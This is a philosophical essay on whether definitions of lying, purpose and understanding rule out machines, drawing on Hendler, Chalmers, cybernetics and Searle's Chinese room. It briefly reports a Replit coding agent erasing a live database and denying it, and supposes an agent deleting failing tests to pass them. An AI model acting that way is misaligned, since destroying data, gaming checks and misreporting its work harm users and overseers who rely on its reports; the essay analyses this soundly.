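# Definitions that rule out machines in debates about deception, agency and goals

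## How a definition can rule machines out

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree over whether machines can deceive, want, act, understand or scheme. They disagree partly about what the machines do and what goes on inside them, and partly about what the words mean. Under some definitions, lying requires an intention, wanting requires a mind that can feel, and acting requires a living body. Someone who accepts such definitions may conclude, without examining any machine, that no machine lies, wants or acts. Warnings about AI use the same words, so a reader who believes that machines cannot deceive may think a warning about deceptive machines is empty.

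Most of the machines in these debates are language models. A language model is a large neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it to predict the next fragment of text in a vast body of writing, then usually train it further to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. An AI agent is a model running inside software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or command line, and take many steps towards a task. "Agent" is an industry term, and using it does not settle whether the system has agency in the philosophical sense.

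### From a definition to a danger

*Would AI Lie to You?*, an article in Communications of the ACM, opens with a test project in which a coding agent from the company Replit erased a live database and then denied it. In the article, the computer scientist James Hendler argued that generative AI cannot lie, because lying means intentionally saying something untrue to make someone believe it, and an AI system has no intentions. He acknowledged that this conclusion has nothing to do with the model: "it has to do with your definition of lying".

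Many arguments about machine minds share this shape, with a further line at the end:

1. X requires Y. (Lying requires an intention.)
2. Machines lack Y.
3. So machines cannot X.
4. So the danger that people describe with the word X is not real.

Hendler stops at the third line. He also recommends software that inspects a model's answers and corrects them, which suggests he doesn't consider the false answers harmless. Others do reach the fourth line, including the philosopher John Searle when he discusses superintelligent machines.

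The first three lines make a valid argument, but the fourth does not follow from them. Moving from "no Y" to "no danger" requires the extra premise that the danger cannot arise without Y. Saying that the danger cannot arise without X makes the same commitment, because X requires Y by the first line. In the Replit case the extra premise looks false. The data disappeared whether or not anything in the agent resembled an intention, and the denial could mislead anyone who relied on it. The programmer Simon Willison, in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, accepts the first three lines and rejects the fourth. He grants that language models are "fancy matrix arithmetic", with no intent and no opinions. He still wants people to be told that ChatGPT will lie to them, because he thinks such a clear warning is worth some loss of accuracy.

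Sometimes the extra premise is true. A person who fears that a chatbot will take revenge out of hatred fears something that requires hatred, so evidence that the chatbot hates nobody should reassure them. Intention can also matter to a forecast even when it makes no difference to the harm already done. A muddled witness makes mistakes in every direction, while a witness who means to mislead tells falsehoods that serve a purpose and changes the story as the questioner learns more. If nothing in a language model works like an intention, its false statements might resemble the muddled witness's, and ordinary error-checking might cope with them. One-sided errors would not prove intention, however, because a flaw in training can also produce them. A defender of Hendler's definition therefore has a serious argument, but settling it requires evidence about patterns in what models do, which the definition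 of "lie" cannot provide.

People claim that "machines lack Y" on two different grounds. In an exclusion by construction, the definition sets conditions that no machine could meet, whatever it did and whatever anyone found inside it. In an exclusion by evidence, someone claims that present machines fail a condition that some machine could meet and a test could detect. The Communications of the ACM article contains an example of each. Hendler says that a model on its own cannot hide anything because "it has no brain or intentions, or notions of secrets". If hiding requires a brain, no experiment on a computer could ever find a case of it. Natalie Bidnick Andreas, of the University of Texas at Austin, says that models do not track their own actions "unless they are specifically built to do so". An engineer could build such a model, and a tester could check whether it tracked its actions.

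The same sentence can often be read either way. "AI has no intentions" is an exclusion by evidence if an intention is a state that steers a plan and that an experiment could reveal, but an exclusion by construction if only a living, conscious creature can have intentions. Hendler's remarks support both readings. He says AI has no desires or intentions, but adds, "The only way you can get that is by giving it to them," which seems to imply that somebody could.

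A definition can acceptably exclude machines by construction. For example, no machine can be a nephew, and we don't need an experiment to know that. But it is a mistake to present such an exclusion as a discovery about machines or as a reason not to worry about them.

### What the definition is for

How far an argument can rely on a definition depends on its author's aim in defining the term. Frej Klem Thomsen (2022), in *What is punishment?*, distinguishes three such aims, which apply well beyond punishment.

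One aim of a definition is to report what competent speakers already mean by a word. Counterexamples count against such a definition. Hendler's does fairly well by this standard, since most people would not call an honest mistake a lie. But speakers formed their habits of usage when only people talked, and those habits may not settle how the word applies to machines.

A stipulation announces what a word will mean for some limited purpose. It can be useful or not, but it can't be false. A research team might stipulate that "deception" will mean any output that systematically produces false beliefs. A critic who points out that dictionaries define the word differently has not refuted the team's measurements. But the team has not shown that its model deceives people in the everyday sense either, so a headline that leaves out the stipulation misreports the result.

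The third aim is explication, which is what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a loose everyday concept with a more exact one that works better for some purpose. Carnap judged an explication by how close it stays to the old concept, how exact it is, how fruitful it is for stating general laws, and how simple it is. His example was the zoologists' concept of a fish, which excludes whales, although ordinary speakers once counted them as fish. An explication may depart from ordinary usage if the benefits justify it.

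Definitions of mental words also differ in what they require. A mentalistic definition requires a mental state, such as a belief, an intention or a conscious desire. A functional definition depends on what a state or behaviour does, whatever the system is made of. Functional definitions of "goal" or "deception" are usually best read as explications, which replace an everyday concept with a more precise one, and it is fair to judge them by whether they are useful.

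Some definitions look like these but are meant to persuade. In *Persuasive Definitions* (1938), the American philosopher Stevenson described speakers who change what a word refers to while keeping the feelings attached to it. His first example is "culture". In an imagined community, the word at first means wide reading and acquaintance with the arts, and people come to use it as praise. Then a speaker says that true culture is really imaginative sensitivity. The speaker wants people to praise imaginative sensitivity instead, and has not discovered anything about culture. Leslie Allan describes such definitions as attempts to make the speaker's own norms true by definition. Both sides in the arguments over AI can do this. Someone who wants to raise alarm can define "scheming" so broadly that it almost covers ordinary errors, while still relying on the word's suggestion of bad intent. Others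 may want to calm people, and can define "real" deception narrowly enough to remove the alarm without any change in the machine's behaviour.

Words like "real" and "true" are also a warning sign because they can be used to protect a claim from counterexamples. The philosopher Antony Flew told of a Scottish newspaper reader who learns of a sex maniac in an English town and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. The next Sunday, the paper reports a worse case from Aberdeen. Instead of withdrawing the claim, the reader says that no true Scotsman would do such a thing. Palomar College's *No True Scotsman*, an entry in a guide to fallacies, identifies the error as excluding observable counterexamples by mere stipulation.

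Not every appeal to a "true" X is a No True Scotsman fallacy. Anderson (2017), in *Is Flew's No True Scotsman Fallacy a true fallacy?*, argues that context can make the move legitimate, for instance when the conversation is about classification. A biologist who says that whales are not truly fish, because they have lungs, commits no fallacy. Whether the move is legitimate depends largely on whether there was a reason for the condition before the counterexample appeared. Hendler meets that standard, since philosophers tied lying to intention long before there were computers. A sceptic who said that machines could not plan, watched one plan, and then added that real planning needs consciousness would be doing what Flew's newspaper reader did.

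The closest match to the four-line argument comes from the philosophy of law. Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences, which appears to commit them to punishing an innocent person whenever that would do enough good, as Pomona College's teaching notes on H. L. A. Hart explain. A utilitarian might answer that punishment is, by definition, something done to an offender for an offence, so nobody can punish the innocent. Hart called this a "definitional stop". It ends the discussion without solving the problem, because a state could still lock up innocent people under another name. Thomsen likewise points out that we would still have to consider the ethics of doing something very similar to punishment to the innocent.

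Hart's warning is compatible with narrow definitions, which, as Thomsen allows, may help people discuss morally different things separately. In *Punishment Moralism*, MirzaeiGhazi (2024) goes further and argues that the worry about definitional stops gives no good reason to keep moral concepts out of the definition of punishment altogether. One can hold either position and still accept that the definition of punishment cannot replace an argument about how to treat the innocent.

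Hart's own definition of punishment excludes non-humans by construction, because it says punishment must come from "human beings other than the offender". Thomsen finds this strange, since it would mean that the Klingons and Vulcans of *Star Trek* could not punish anyone. The definition also requires an intentional act, and Thomsen suspects that this requirement already excludes everything that "human" could usefully exclude. One can test any definition that mentions brains or bodies in the same way, by removing the clause and checking whether the definition loses anything besides its exclusion of machines.

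### Banning the word

Two people who disagree over whether a machine lies may not disagree about the machine, and the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to tell in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). For Chalmers, a dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of a word in it and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. In one of his examples, two people agree that Sue said something false, that she did not believe it to be false, and that she deserves a certain degree of blame. One says that she lied and the other says that she did not, but they disagree only about the meaning of "lie", not about Sue.

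To apply the test, the parties stop using the disputed word and try to state, without it, something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they can, the dispute had substance and they now have a clearer version of it, but if they can't, it was probably verbal. Where each side has its own definition of X, Chalmers suggests a variant in which the parties replace X with X1 and X2, one for each definition, and see whether they disagree about either.

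Computer scientists have long compared the question of whether machines can think to the question of whether submarines can swim. Ann might say that submarines swim and Bob that they do not. Without the word "swim", they would agree on all the facts: a submarine moves under water by its own power, has a propeller but no limbs or tail, and travels at a certain speed and depth. They would also agree if they separated two senses of the word. Submarines do not swim if swimming means moving through water by moving parts of one's body, but they do if it means moving through water under one's own power. The dispute is therefore verbal. English usage is also inconsistent here, since the same speakers who deny that submarines swim say that aeroplanes fly.

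Suppose next that Bob runs a harbour in wartime, and argues that the harbour needs no underwater net because submarines cannot swim. He has shown that submarines do not swim1, but the danger to the harbour comes from things that swim2. This is the four-line argument again, with its gap easier to see. Bob could have made a better argument from the same definition. He could have said that a submarine has no flexing body, so it would make a kind of noise that a fish does not, and the harbour's microphones would pick it up. In this argument the missing feature is relevant to the danger, and Ann can dispute the point by going out and listening.

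Chalmers notes limits to the method, including that many disputes are only partly verbal. Even if we stop using the word "lie" in the Replit case, some questions remain, such as whether the agent had a record of the deletion available when it produced the denial, and whether it would have produced the same denial if the log had been open on the user's screen. These questions have answers, but the answers don't follow from Hendler's definition.

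Some words are so basic that banning them leaves speakers unable to say what they disagree about. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it would stop people from stating real moral disputes without showing that those disputes were verbal. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English. "Conscious" is a plausible candidate, and many arguments against machine minds ultimately depend on it.

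A dispute over a word can also have real consequences, even when everyone agrees on the other facts. If a by-law forbids swimming in the harbour, somebody has to decide whether it covers a remote-controlled submarine, and a person may be fined as a result. Chalmers makes this point about contracts, about "murder", and about words such as "torture" that carry a judgement. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a dispute merely verbal amounts to saying that the parties should declare it over, so the label needs some care.

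### Dennett's stances

People often use mental words about machines without any settled view about minds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how such talk can help predict what a system will do. Someone who takes the design stance predicts a system's behaviour from what its makers built it to do. A person who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven without knowing anything about its circuits. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as having beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever would be sensible given those. Dennett's standard example was a chess computer. An opponent who knows nothing about its program can still predict that it will move its queen out of danger, because it "wants" to win and "sees" the threat.

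Dennett held that when the intentional stance predicts a system reliably and in detail, there is no further fact about whether the system *really* has beliefs. Many philosophers reject that. They say that a system can behave as if it had a belief without having one, and that attributing the belief to it can be useful without being true. But a person can use the stance without agreeing with Dennett. Someone who says "The model wants to pass the test" may mean only that we can predict the model well by assuming it will do whatever leads to a pass.

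The design stance is hard to apply to language models because developers choose the data and the training method, and only then find out how the model behaves. Assuming that a model will do what it was built to do is therefore a weak guide in the cases that worry people, such as when an agent erases a database nobody asked it to erase. The intentional stance can also fail, as when a model that has behaved like a competent planner for an hour does something no sensible planner would do. Which stance predicts better has to be tested case by case.

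Three questions are worth asking of any definition that leaves machines out:

1. What finding could show that a machine meets it? If no finding could, the exclusion is by construction, and laboratory results cannot count for it any more than against it.
2. Does the claim about risk use the word in that sense? If the person giving the warning meant swim2, a proof about swim1 does not answer it.
3. If people stop using this word for the behaviour, what word is left? "Malfunction" suggests that something broke, and "error" suggests that there is no pattern to find. Mental words also tend to come back by another door. In the same interview in which she warns against reading intentions into AI, Bidnick Andreas explains that apparent deception is often "just the model trying to produce a response" that sounds appropriate, and "trying" is not obviously a smaller claim about a machine than "lying".

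## Purpose: whether a machine can have a goal without a desire

To try is to act towards a goal, so whether a machine can try depends on what it takes to have a goal. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow defined purpose without mentioning desires. Under their definition, a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship has a purpose. (Teleology is the explanation of things by their ends.) Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's work during the Second World War on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the definition, and the two sides debated it in the journal *Philosophy of Science*.

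### The torpedo and the clock

Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to study objects from the outside, through their inputs and outputs, and deliberately left out internal structure. An input is any outside event that changes the object, and an output is any change the object produces in its surroundings. They defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Because this definition covers nearly everything, they repeatedly divided behaviour in two and kept the half that interested them.

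"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first separates active from passive behaviour. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which controls the wind's energy without providing it.

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow divided active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but they held that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. For example, someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the purpose, and the right muscle contractions follow automatically.

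Many machines fail this test. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock runs in an orderly way without heading toward any final condition. People use guns for definite purposes, but they can also fire them at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism passes, because reaching the target is part of how it works.

The next division concerns feedback. In negative feedback, signals from the goal tell the object how far off it is, and the object acts to reduce the error. The simplest textbook version fits on one line. If *g* is the goal and *x* is the present state, the device changes *x* at the rate

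dx/dt = k(g − x), with k > 0.

Negative feedback raises *x* when it is too low and lowers it when it is too high, so the error shrinks towards zero. Real devices respond late and can overshoot. A machine that chases a moving light may swing too far one way, then further the other way, and finally miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. They called behaviour under negative feedback "teleological". In their terms, a snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before any signal from the eye could correct it.

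They were not quite consistent here, since they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, thinks they used "feedback" in two ways. A signal from the frog starts the snake's strike, whereas signals from a ship correct the torpedo throughout its run.

Some teleological behaviour involves prediction. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. The cat has to foresee only the mouse's path, while someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee both the target's path and the stone's. A slinger or archer has to foresee even more. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many such orders of prediction they can manage. They allowed that organisms and machines differ deeply in their materials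 and structure, but found the same broad classes of behaviour in both.

The torpedo turns because of the signals it is receiving now, so explaining its purpose does not require the future to cause the past. That requirement had hurt teleology's reputation.

### Taylor's objections

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, made the minor objection that a perfectly static object would count as behaving under the 1943 definition if things moved around it. His main objection, according to Hayles (1999) in *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled*, argued that "purpose" now either applied to any behaviour at all or relied on purposes that a human observer had read into the machine.

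Two of Taylor's examples were a clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve and a submarine that follows a boat because a cable ties them together. The clock reaches a final condition at a definite correlation in time with another event. The submarine keeps a definite relation in space to the boat, and turns after the boat turns. An observer who could not see the cable might think the submarine was pursuing the boat.

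These examples show, without assuming anything about minds, that the 1943 definition is too broad. One could answer that nothing directs the clock towards midnight, but that answer relies on the word "directed", which the definition was supposed to explain.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor that one can easily tell the clock and the submarine from machines that use negative feedback. They were right, but as Hayles points out, they had to describe the insides of the machines to say how, and their original method had left the insides out. This is a serious problem for their method, but much less of one for the idea that a torpedo has a purpose, because a definition can mention sensors and error signals without mentioning a mind.

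Rosenblueth and Wiener gave the example of a car chasing a man, and asked what difference it makes whether a human or a set of mechanical controls is driving. The man has to jump out of the way whether or not the driver has desires. The difference might matter to him a moment later, since he can plead with a human driver.

Another change to their scheme helped them less. Nahas reports that the 1950 reply allowed for passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a loaded roulette wheel. If a compass needle has a purpose, Taylor seems right that they had stretched the word.

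In a second reply, Taylor accepted one of their criticisms, that the first had offered no account of purpose to replace theirs, and gave an account that relied on desire and belief. As an objection to calling the torpedo purposeful, this only restates the view that purpose needs a mind. It gives people who accept the feedback definition no reason to abandon it.

The account does have an advantage when the goal is missing or does not exist. A search of the house for keys that are at the office plainly has a purpose, but the keys send no signals and the search cannot end with them in hand. The same is true of an expedition to find a city that never existed. The 1943 definition is too narrow for these cases because it requires the goal to be out in the world and sending signals. An explanation based on desire and belief covers them easily, since people can want what does not exist and believe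 that it does.

Even a thermostat can pursue a goal that does not exist. If it is set to 30 degrees in a house whose heater can only manage 20, it will run the heater all winter. The 30-degree room exists only as a setting inside the thermostat, which it compares with the temperature. Missing goals therefore show that the goal must be recorded in the system somehow. Whether such a record can mean anything to a machine is a separate question.

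Taylor's broad use of "belief" also weakens the exclusion of machines. For Taylor, a man whose chair collapses believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair, and desire works the same way. But if someone can have a belief without thinking it, it is not obvious what the torpedo lacks. One could add that the man *could* have thought about the chair and the torpedo could not. That may be a good condition, but it needs its own argument.

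Bennett, a philosopher who worked on the minds of animals, reversed Taylor's order of explanation and placed belief and desire inside a broader theory of goals. On this view, those concepts apply strongly to humans and apes and progressively less to other animals, some of which have only weaker analogues of beliefs and desires. Having a desire would then be a rich way of having a goal, and some creatures could have goals without desires.

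The old dispute also comes partly from two senses of the word "intrinsic". Rosenblueth and colleagues said that a torpedo's purpose is intrinsic, meaning it belongs to the way the torpedo performs. In the tradition of Aristotle and Kant, which Nahas defends, a purpose is intrinsic only if it originates in the thing itself, so a knife's purpose is extrinsic because its maker or user supplies it. Once we separate the two senses, both sides can agree that the torpedo steers itself and that a navy chose its target. Nahas still objects that extrinsic purposes must ultimately come from some agent with purposes of its own.

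### The marble in the bowl

Later writers tried to repair the feedback account by describing goal-directed behaviour more carefully. The philosopher Ernest Nagel relied on two features. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the same state by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, it adjusts to whatever threatens to prevent that state. A mammal's body shows both features when it keeps its blood at about 90% water. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and its muscles change how fast they release water into it.

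But a marble in a bowl also does both. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. The marble returns to the bottom whichever way you push it. If the bowl is full of honey, the marble's motion near the bottom even follows the equation given above, with the lowest point as *g*. No measurement of the marble's path could show that the thermostat has a goal and the marble does not.

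Bedau considers the attempted repairs in turn. One requires a goal-directed system to depend on at least two independent variables, but a pendulum on a rubber band does, since it depends on gravity and on the temperature, which changes the band's length. Another requires two independent forces to restore the goal state, but a steel pendulum above a magnet has two. Requiring the forces to coordinate as well would exclude the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood. Nagel finally proposed that the system's own structure must produce the balance, as when a governor regulates a steam engine only while connected to it. Bedau replies that a bowl meets this condition too, because it stops returning the marble if it is broken.

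Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to define goals without reference to value. That may be right if the aim is to explain why animals have kidneys. But if the aim is mainly to predict behavior, such as where a torpedo will go next, there is a more modest repair. A system with a goal in the feedback sense has a reading of how close it is to the goal, and that reading can be wrong. A candle held under a thermostat makes the house cold because it changes the reading without warming the rest of the house. The same error is impossible for a marble, which has no reading of its position apart from the position itself. This test separates the thermostat from the marble without mentioning desire, although, given how well Bedau's pendulums have done so far, someone could probably build one that passes it too.

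### Goals from history and goals from prediction

Another family of accounts, whose best-known defenders include Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan, explains a thing's purpose by how it came to be there. Hearts are for pumping because earlier hearts pumped, which helped the animals that had them survive and reproduce. *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (Ayala, 1970) describes natural selection as a mechanistic process that accounts for structures directed at ends, and nobody supposes that natural selection wants anything. Learning can play the same role within one lifetime. If a rat presses a lever because earlier presses brought food, the food explains the pressing whether or not the rat thinks about it.

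In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Butterfill contrasts historical explanations, such as Millikan's, with explanations by belief and desire, and argues that there are two kinds of purposive action. Some actions happen because the agent is aware of reasons for them, and others happen without that awareness. If that is right, Taylor and the cyberneticians may each have described one kind, and their dispute was at least partly verbal in Chalmers's sense.

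If a thing's goals depend on its history, an exact copy of a torpedo that came together by chance would have no goal, because nobody designed it and nothing selected it, even though it would still sink the ship. History also tends to leave open which goal a thing has. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its pond are mostly flies. Selection could have favoured catching flies or catching small dark things, and the frog's history fits both as long as the two go together.

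The remaining account, from Dennett's intentional stance, holds that a system has a goal if assuming the goal predicts its behaviour better than any comparably simple description that leaves it out. This gives a reason to exclude the marble, since the shape of the bowl and gravity predict its path just as well without assuming that it "wants to be at the bottom". Bedau objects to making goals depend on human interest, because there are surely organisms that nobody will ever discover, and they have goals too. But assuming a goal could still be the best way to predict an organism's behaviour, even if nobody ever makes the prediction.

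These accounts often agree under normal conditions and diverge when something changes. The thermostat and the candle are one example, and another is a simple heat-seeking missile whose target drops a burning flare. Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. If we think of the missile that way, its goal is to keep a hot spot in the middle of its sensor, and we should expect it to follow the flare. If its goal comes from its history instead, the goal is to hit the aircraft, because engineers kept the designs that did so, and following the flare is a mistake. Both descriptions are useful, but only the first gives the pilot a reason to drop a flare. The predictive account agrees with the first here, because we can predict the missile's path by assuming it is after heat, but not by assuming it is after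 the aircraft. Attributing a goal to the thermostat hardly improves on the predictions we can make from its wiring diagram.

A chess program cannot receive signals from a checkmate that hasn't happened, and it may lose every game. But it recalculates after each of its opponent's moves and looks much further ahead than the cat. If the rules changed so that the first player to lose all their pieces won, an ordinary program would go on defending its queen. "It wants to win" predicts the program's moves very well under the usual rules but wrongly under the new ones, so "it plays for checkmate" was the better description all along. The program's design history supports the same answer. A human player would change plans on hearing the new rule, and this difference in flexibility shows up in the moves themselves.

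Language-model agents are harder cases, because people can give them a new goal in a sentence. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program until it passes its tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, edits the code and runs the tests again. This is negative feedback, and the goal is recorded in the user's request. If the agent can also edit the tests, deleting a failing test removes the error signal as effectively as repairing the code. Anyone who thinks of the agent only as an error-reducer should therefore treat deletion as a real possibility, like the flare. The agent's training may not settle which it will do. If people or automatic checks rewarded passing tests, and the programs that passed usually worked, then training favoured both the goal of passing tests and the goal of producing working programs, as selection did with the frog's two possible goals. Finding out which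 goal predicts the agent's behaviour requires observing it in a case where the two require different actions.

### Measuring how firmly a system pursues a goal

Psychologists had a test of this kind long before language models. *Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* (1980) sets out Tolman and Pepper's thesis that an agent acts with a purpose if and only if it "persists until" the goal and is "docile" with respect to it. An agent persists if, when its first response fails, it tries others until one works. Docility is roughly teachability, meaning that the agent gets better at choosing the responses that work. A towed submarine fails the test because it tries nothing else if you cut the cable.

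One can apply the same test to a software agent by blocking its usual route and recording what it does next. One can also measure how much better an assumed goal predicts the agent's behavior than chance does. Suppose an agent chooses among four routes on each of ten occasions. Random choice gives any particular sequence a probability of about one in a million. If the assumption that the agent is heading for a certain file gives each of its actual choices a probability of 0.9, the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.35, which is about 366,000 times higher than under random choice.

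Chance is an easy explanation to rule out, however. If the file was always on the left, "it always goes left" would explain the result equally well, and the number would be no evidence of a goal. The tester has to move the file. An agent that follows it to its new place gives much better evidence of a goal than one that repeats the old route, however reliably.

Poor results need to be interpreted as carefully as good ones. An agent that stops at a locked door with a file behind it may not be pursuing the file, or it may not know how to open doors. One way to check is to ask it to open a door as a separate task. If it can do that easily but never does it to reach the file, lack of skill does not explain the failure.

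## Understanding: whether symbols can mean anything to a machine

A thermostat's setting of 30 degrees controls the heater, but that doesn't settle whether the setting means anything to the thermostat. People asked this about computers almost as soon as there were any. In June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture in London, *The mind of mechanical man*, in which he refused to call a machine the equal of a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols", and know that it had written it. In *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves traces how this lecture helped provoke the mathematician Alan Turing into writing his best-known paper on the subject. Turing first replied with a joke to a reporter from *The Times*, saying that he didn't think one could draw the line even at sonnets, though another machine would better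 appreciate a sonnet by a machine.

Jefferson also said that no mechanism could feel pleasure or grief, though artificially signalling them was "an easy contrivance". If he meant that any sign of feeling from a machine is artificial, no sign could count as evidence that a machine feels, and he had excluded machines by definition. If he meant only that easily contrived signals prove nothing, a better machine might satisfy him.

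Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, hoped for the second reading. He pointed out that examiners already ask questions aloud to tell whether a student understands something or has learnt it like a parrot. In his imaginary examination, the machine has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call this an easy contrivance. He thought anyone who still did would have to say that the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine, which would also mean that nobody could know that other people think.

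This last step is hasty. Our evidence about other people goes beyond their conversation, because they have brains like ours. Jefferson could therefore doubt the machine without doubting his neighbours, although the difference in materials is a reason for doubt rather than proof.

Turing also refused to settle the question by the common meaning of "think". If usage decided it, he wrote, we could find out whether machines think by taking a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and asked instead whether a computer could do well in a game where an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to tell who is who. He allowed that a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose, so he did not define thinking as success in this game. He also predicted that by the end of the century people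 would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, but some people still contradict them. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an essay on the language of AI, states, "They do not think; they compute."

That denial needs an argument that computing is not enough for thinking. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, offered the beginnings of one at a Manchester seminar in October 1949. According to the notes published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, he said that no formal system can capture the "Semantic Function", roughly what symbols mean. He added that a mind, unlike a machine, cannot be fully specified. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet.

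### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) made an argument about meaning that people still debate. He had in mind a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but the program could answer such questions much as a person would, and some researchers held that it literally understood the stories.

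Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he passes out answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, and he doesn't understand a word. One can set out the argument like this:

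1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols by shape, whatever the symbols stand for.
2. Minds have contents. The belief that it is raining is about rain.
3. Following formal rules is not enough to produce contents, as the man in the room is supposed to show.
4. So running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

The fourth line follows from the others, and few people object to the first two, so the dispute is mostly about the third.

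Philosophers call the aboutness in the second line intentionality, a term that covers beliefs and desires as well as intentions. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk, but only because shoppers use it that way. A shopper's thought of milk seems to be about milk without anyone else's help, which philosophers call original intentionality. Searle held that computers have only the kind that the shopping list has. He argued that a computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" has no idea that "4" means four, and that its users supply the meaning.

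*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a rival account by Mollo and Millière. It extends the historical theory of purpose, according to which hearts are for pumping because of what earlier hearts did. On this account, an internal state represents something if a process of selection gave it that function, and training is such a process. A model's state could then be about bridges even if no user had ever interpreted it, and it would be in error if a tunnel set it off. Searle would not accept this as a description of meaning, but anyone who does has a definition of original intentionality that doesn't exclude machines.

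### Two replies and Searle's answers

According to the systems reply, it is the whole system that understands Chinese, including the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The man then contains the whole system, Searle argued, but still understands no Chinese. Searle also objected that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that the stomach understands, since at some level of description it processes information too.

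In his answer about memorising, Searle assumes that if the man doesn't understand, no part of him could. That isn't true of abilities in general, since a man's kidneys regulate the water in his blood and he may have no idea how to do it. Searle had a second answer to people who say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language. He said the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But this describes the Chinese subsystem as it seems to the English speaker. If we asked in Chinese what a hamburger is, we would get a good answer. Searle would say that the answer is more squiggles, his opponents would say that it is what understanding looks like from outside, and each side can fairly accuse the other of assuming its conclusion.

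The story also makes the work sound easier than it is. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each fragment of text. At one a second, the man would need over 6,000 years to produce the first fragment of his answer. We may be confident that nothing in that process understands Chinese partly because we picture a task he could finish in an afternoon. Searle could reply that doing meaningless operations faster, or doing more of them, doesn't give them meaning. That may be right, but imagining the man at work doesn't establish it.

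The robot reply is based on a different complaint, that the symbols in the room have no connection with the world. In this version, the computer is in a robot with a television camera and limbs, so that hamburgers cause its hamburger symbols and the symbols guide its hand. Searle first noted that this concedes part of his point, because a camera is more than a program. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and some of those he passes out move the legs, but he doesn't know that, and he still learns no Chinese. This shows that the man doesn't acquire meanings from the camera, but it again leaves open whether the robot as a whole does.

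### Does the argument exclude machines by construction?

The essay's contrast between thinking and computing goes further than Searle did. His answer to "Could a machine think?" was "obviously, yes", because we are such machines. He thought an artificial machine could also think if it duplicated the relevant causal powers of the brain. Whether a different chemistry could produce thought, as it might in Martians, was to him an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He didn't hold that computing rules out thinking, since he accepted that people are instances of any number of programs.

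For programs as such, though, the exclusion is built into the argument. Searle considered a robot with a computer for a brain that behaved just like a person. He agreed that it would be rational, and indeed irresistible, to credit the robot with a mind if we knew nothing more about it. But he said we should stop doing so once we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. On this view, no behaviour could show that a program understands, and neither could finding more program inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that the target is functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal roles. A functionalist will reject the third premise for a program with the right organisation.

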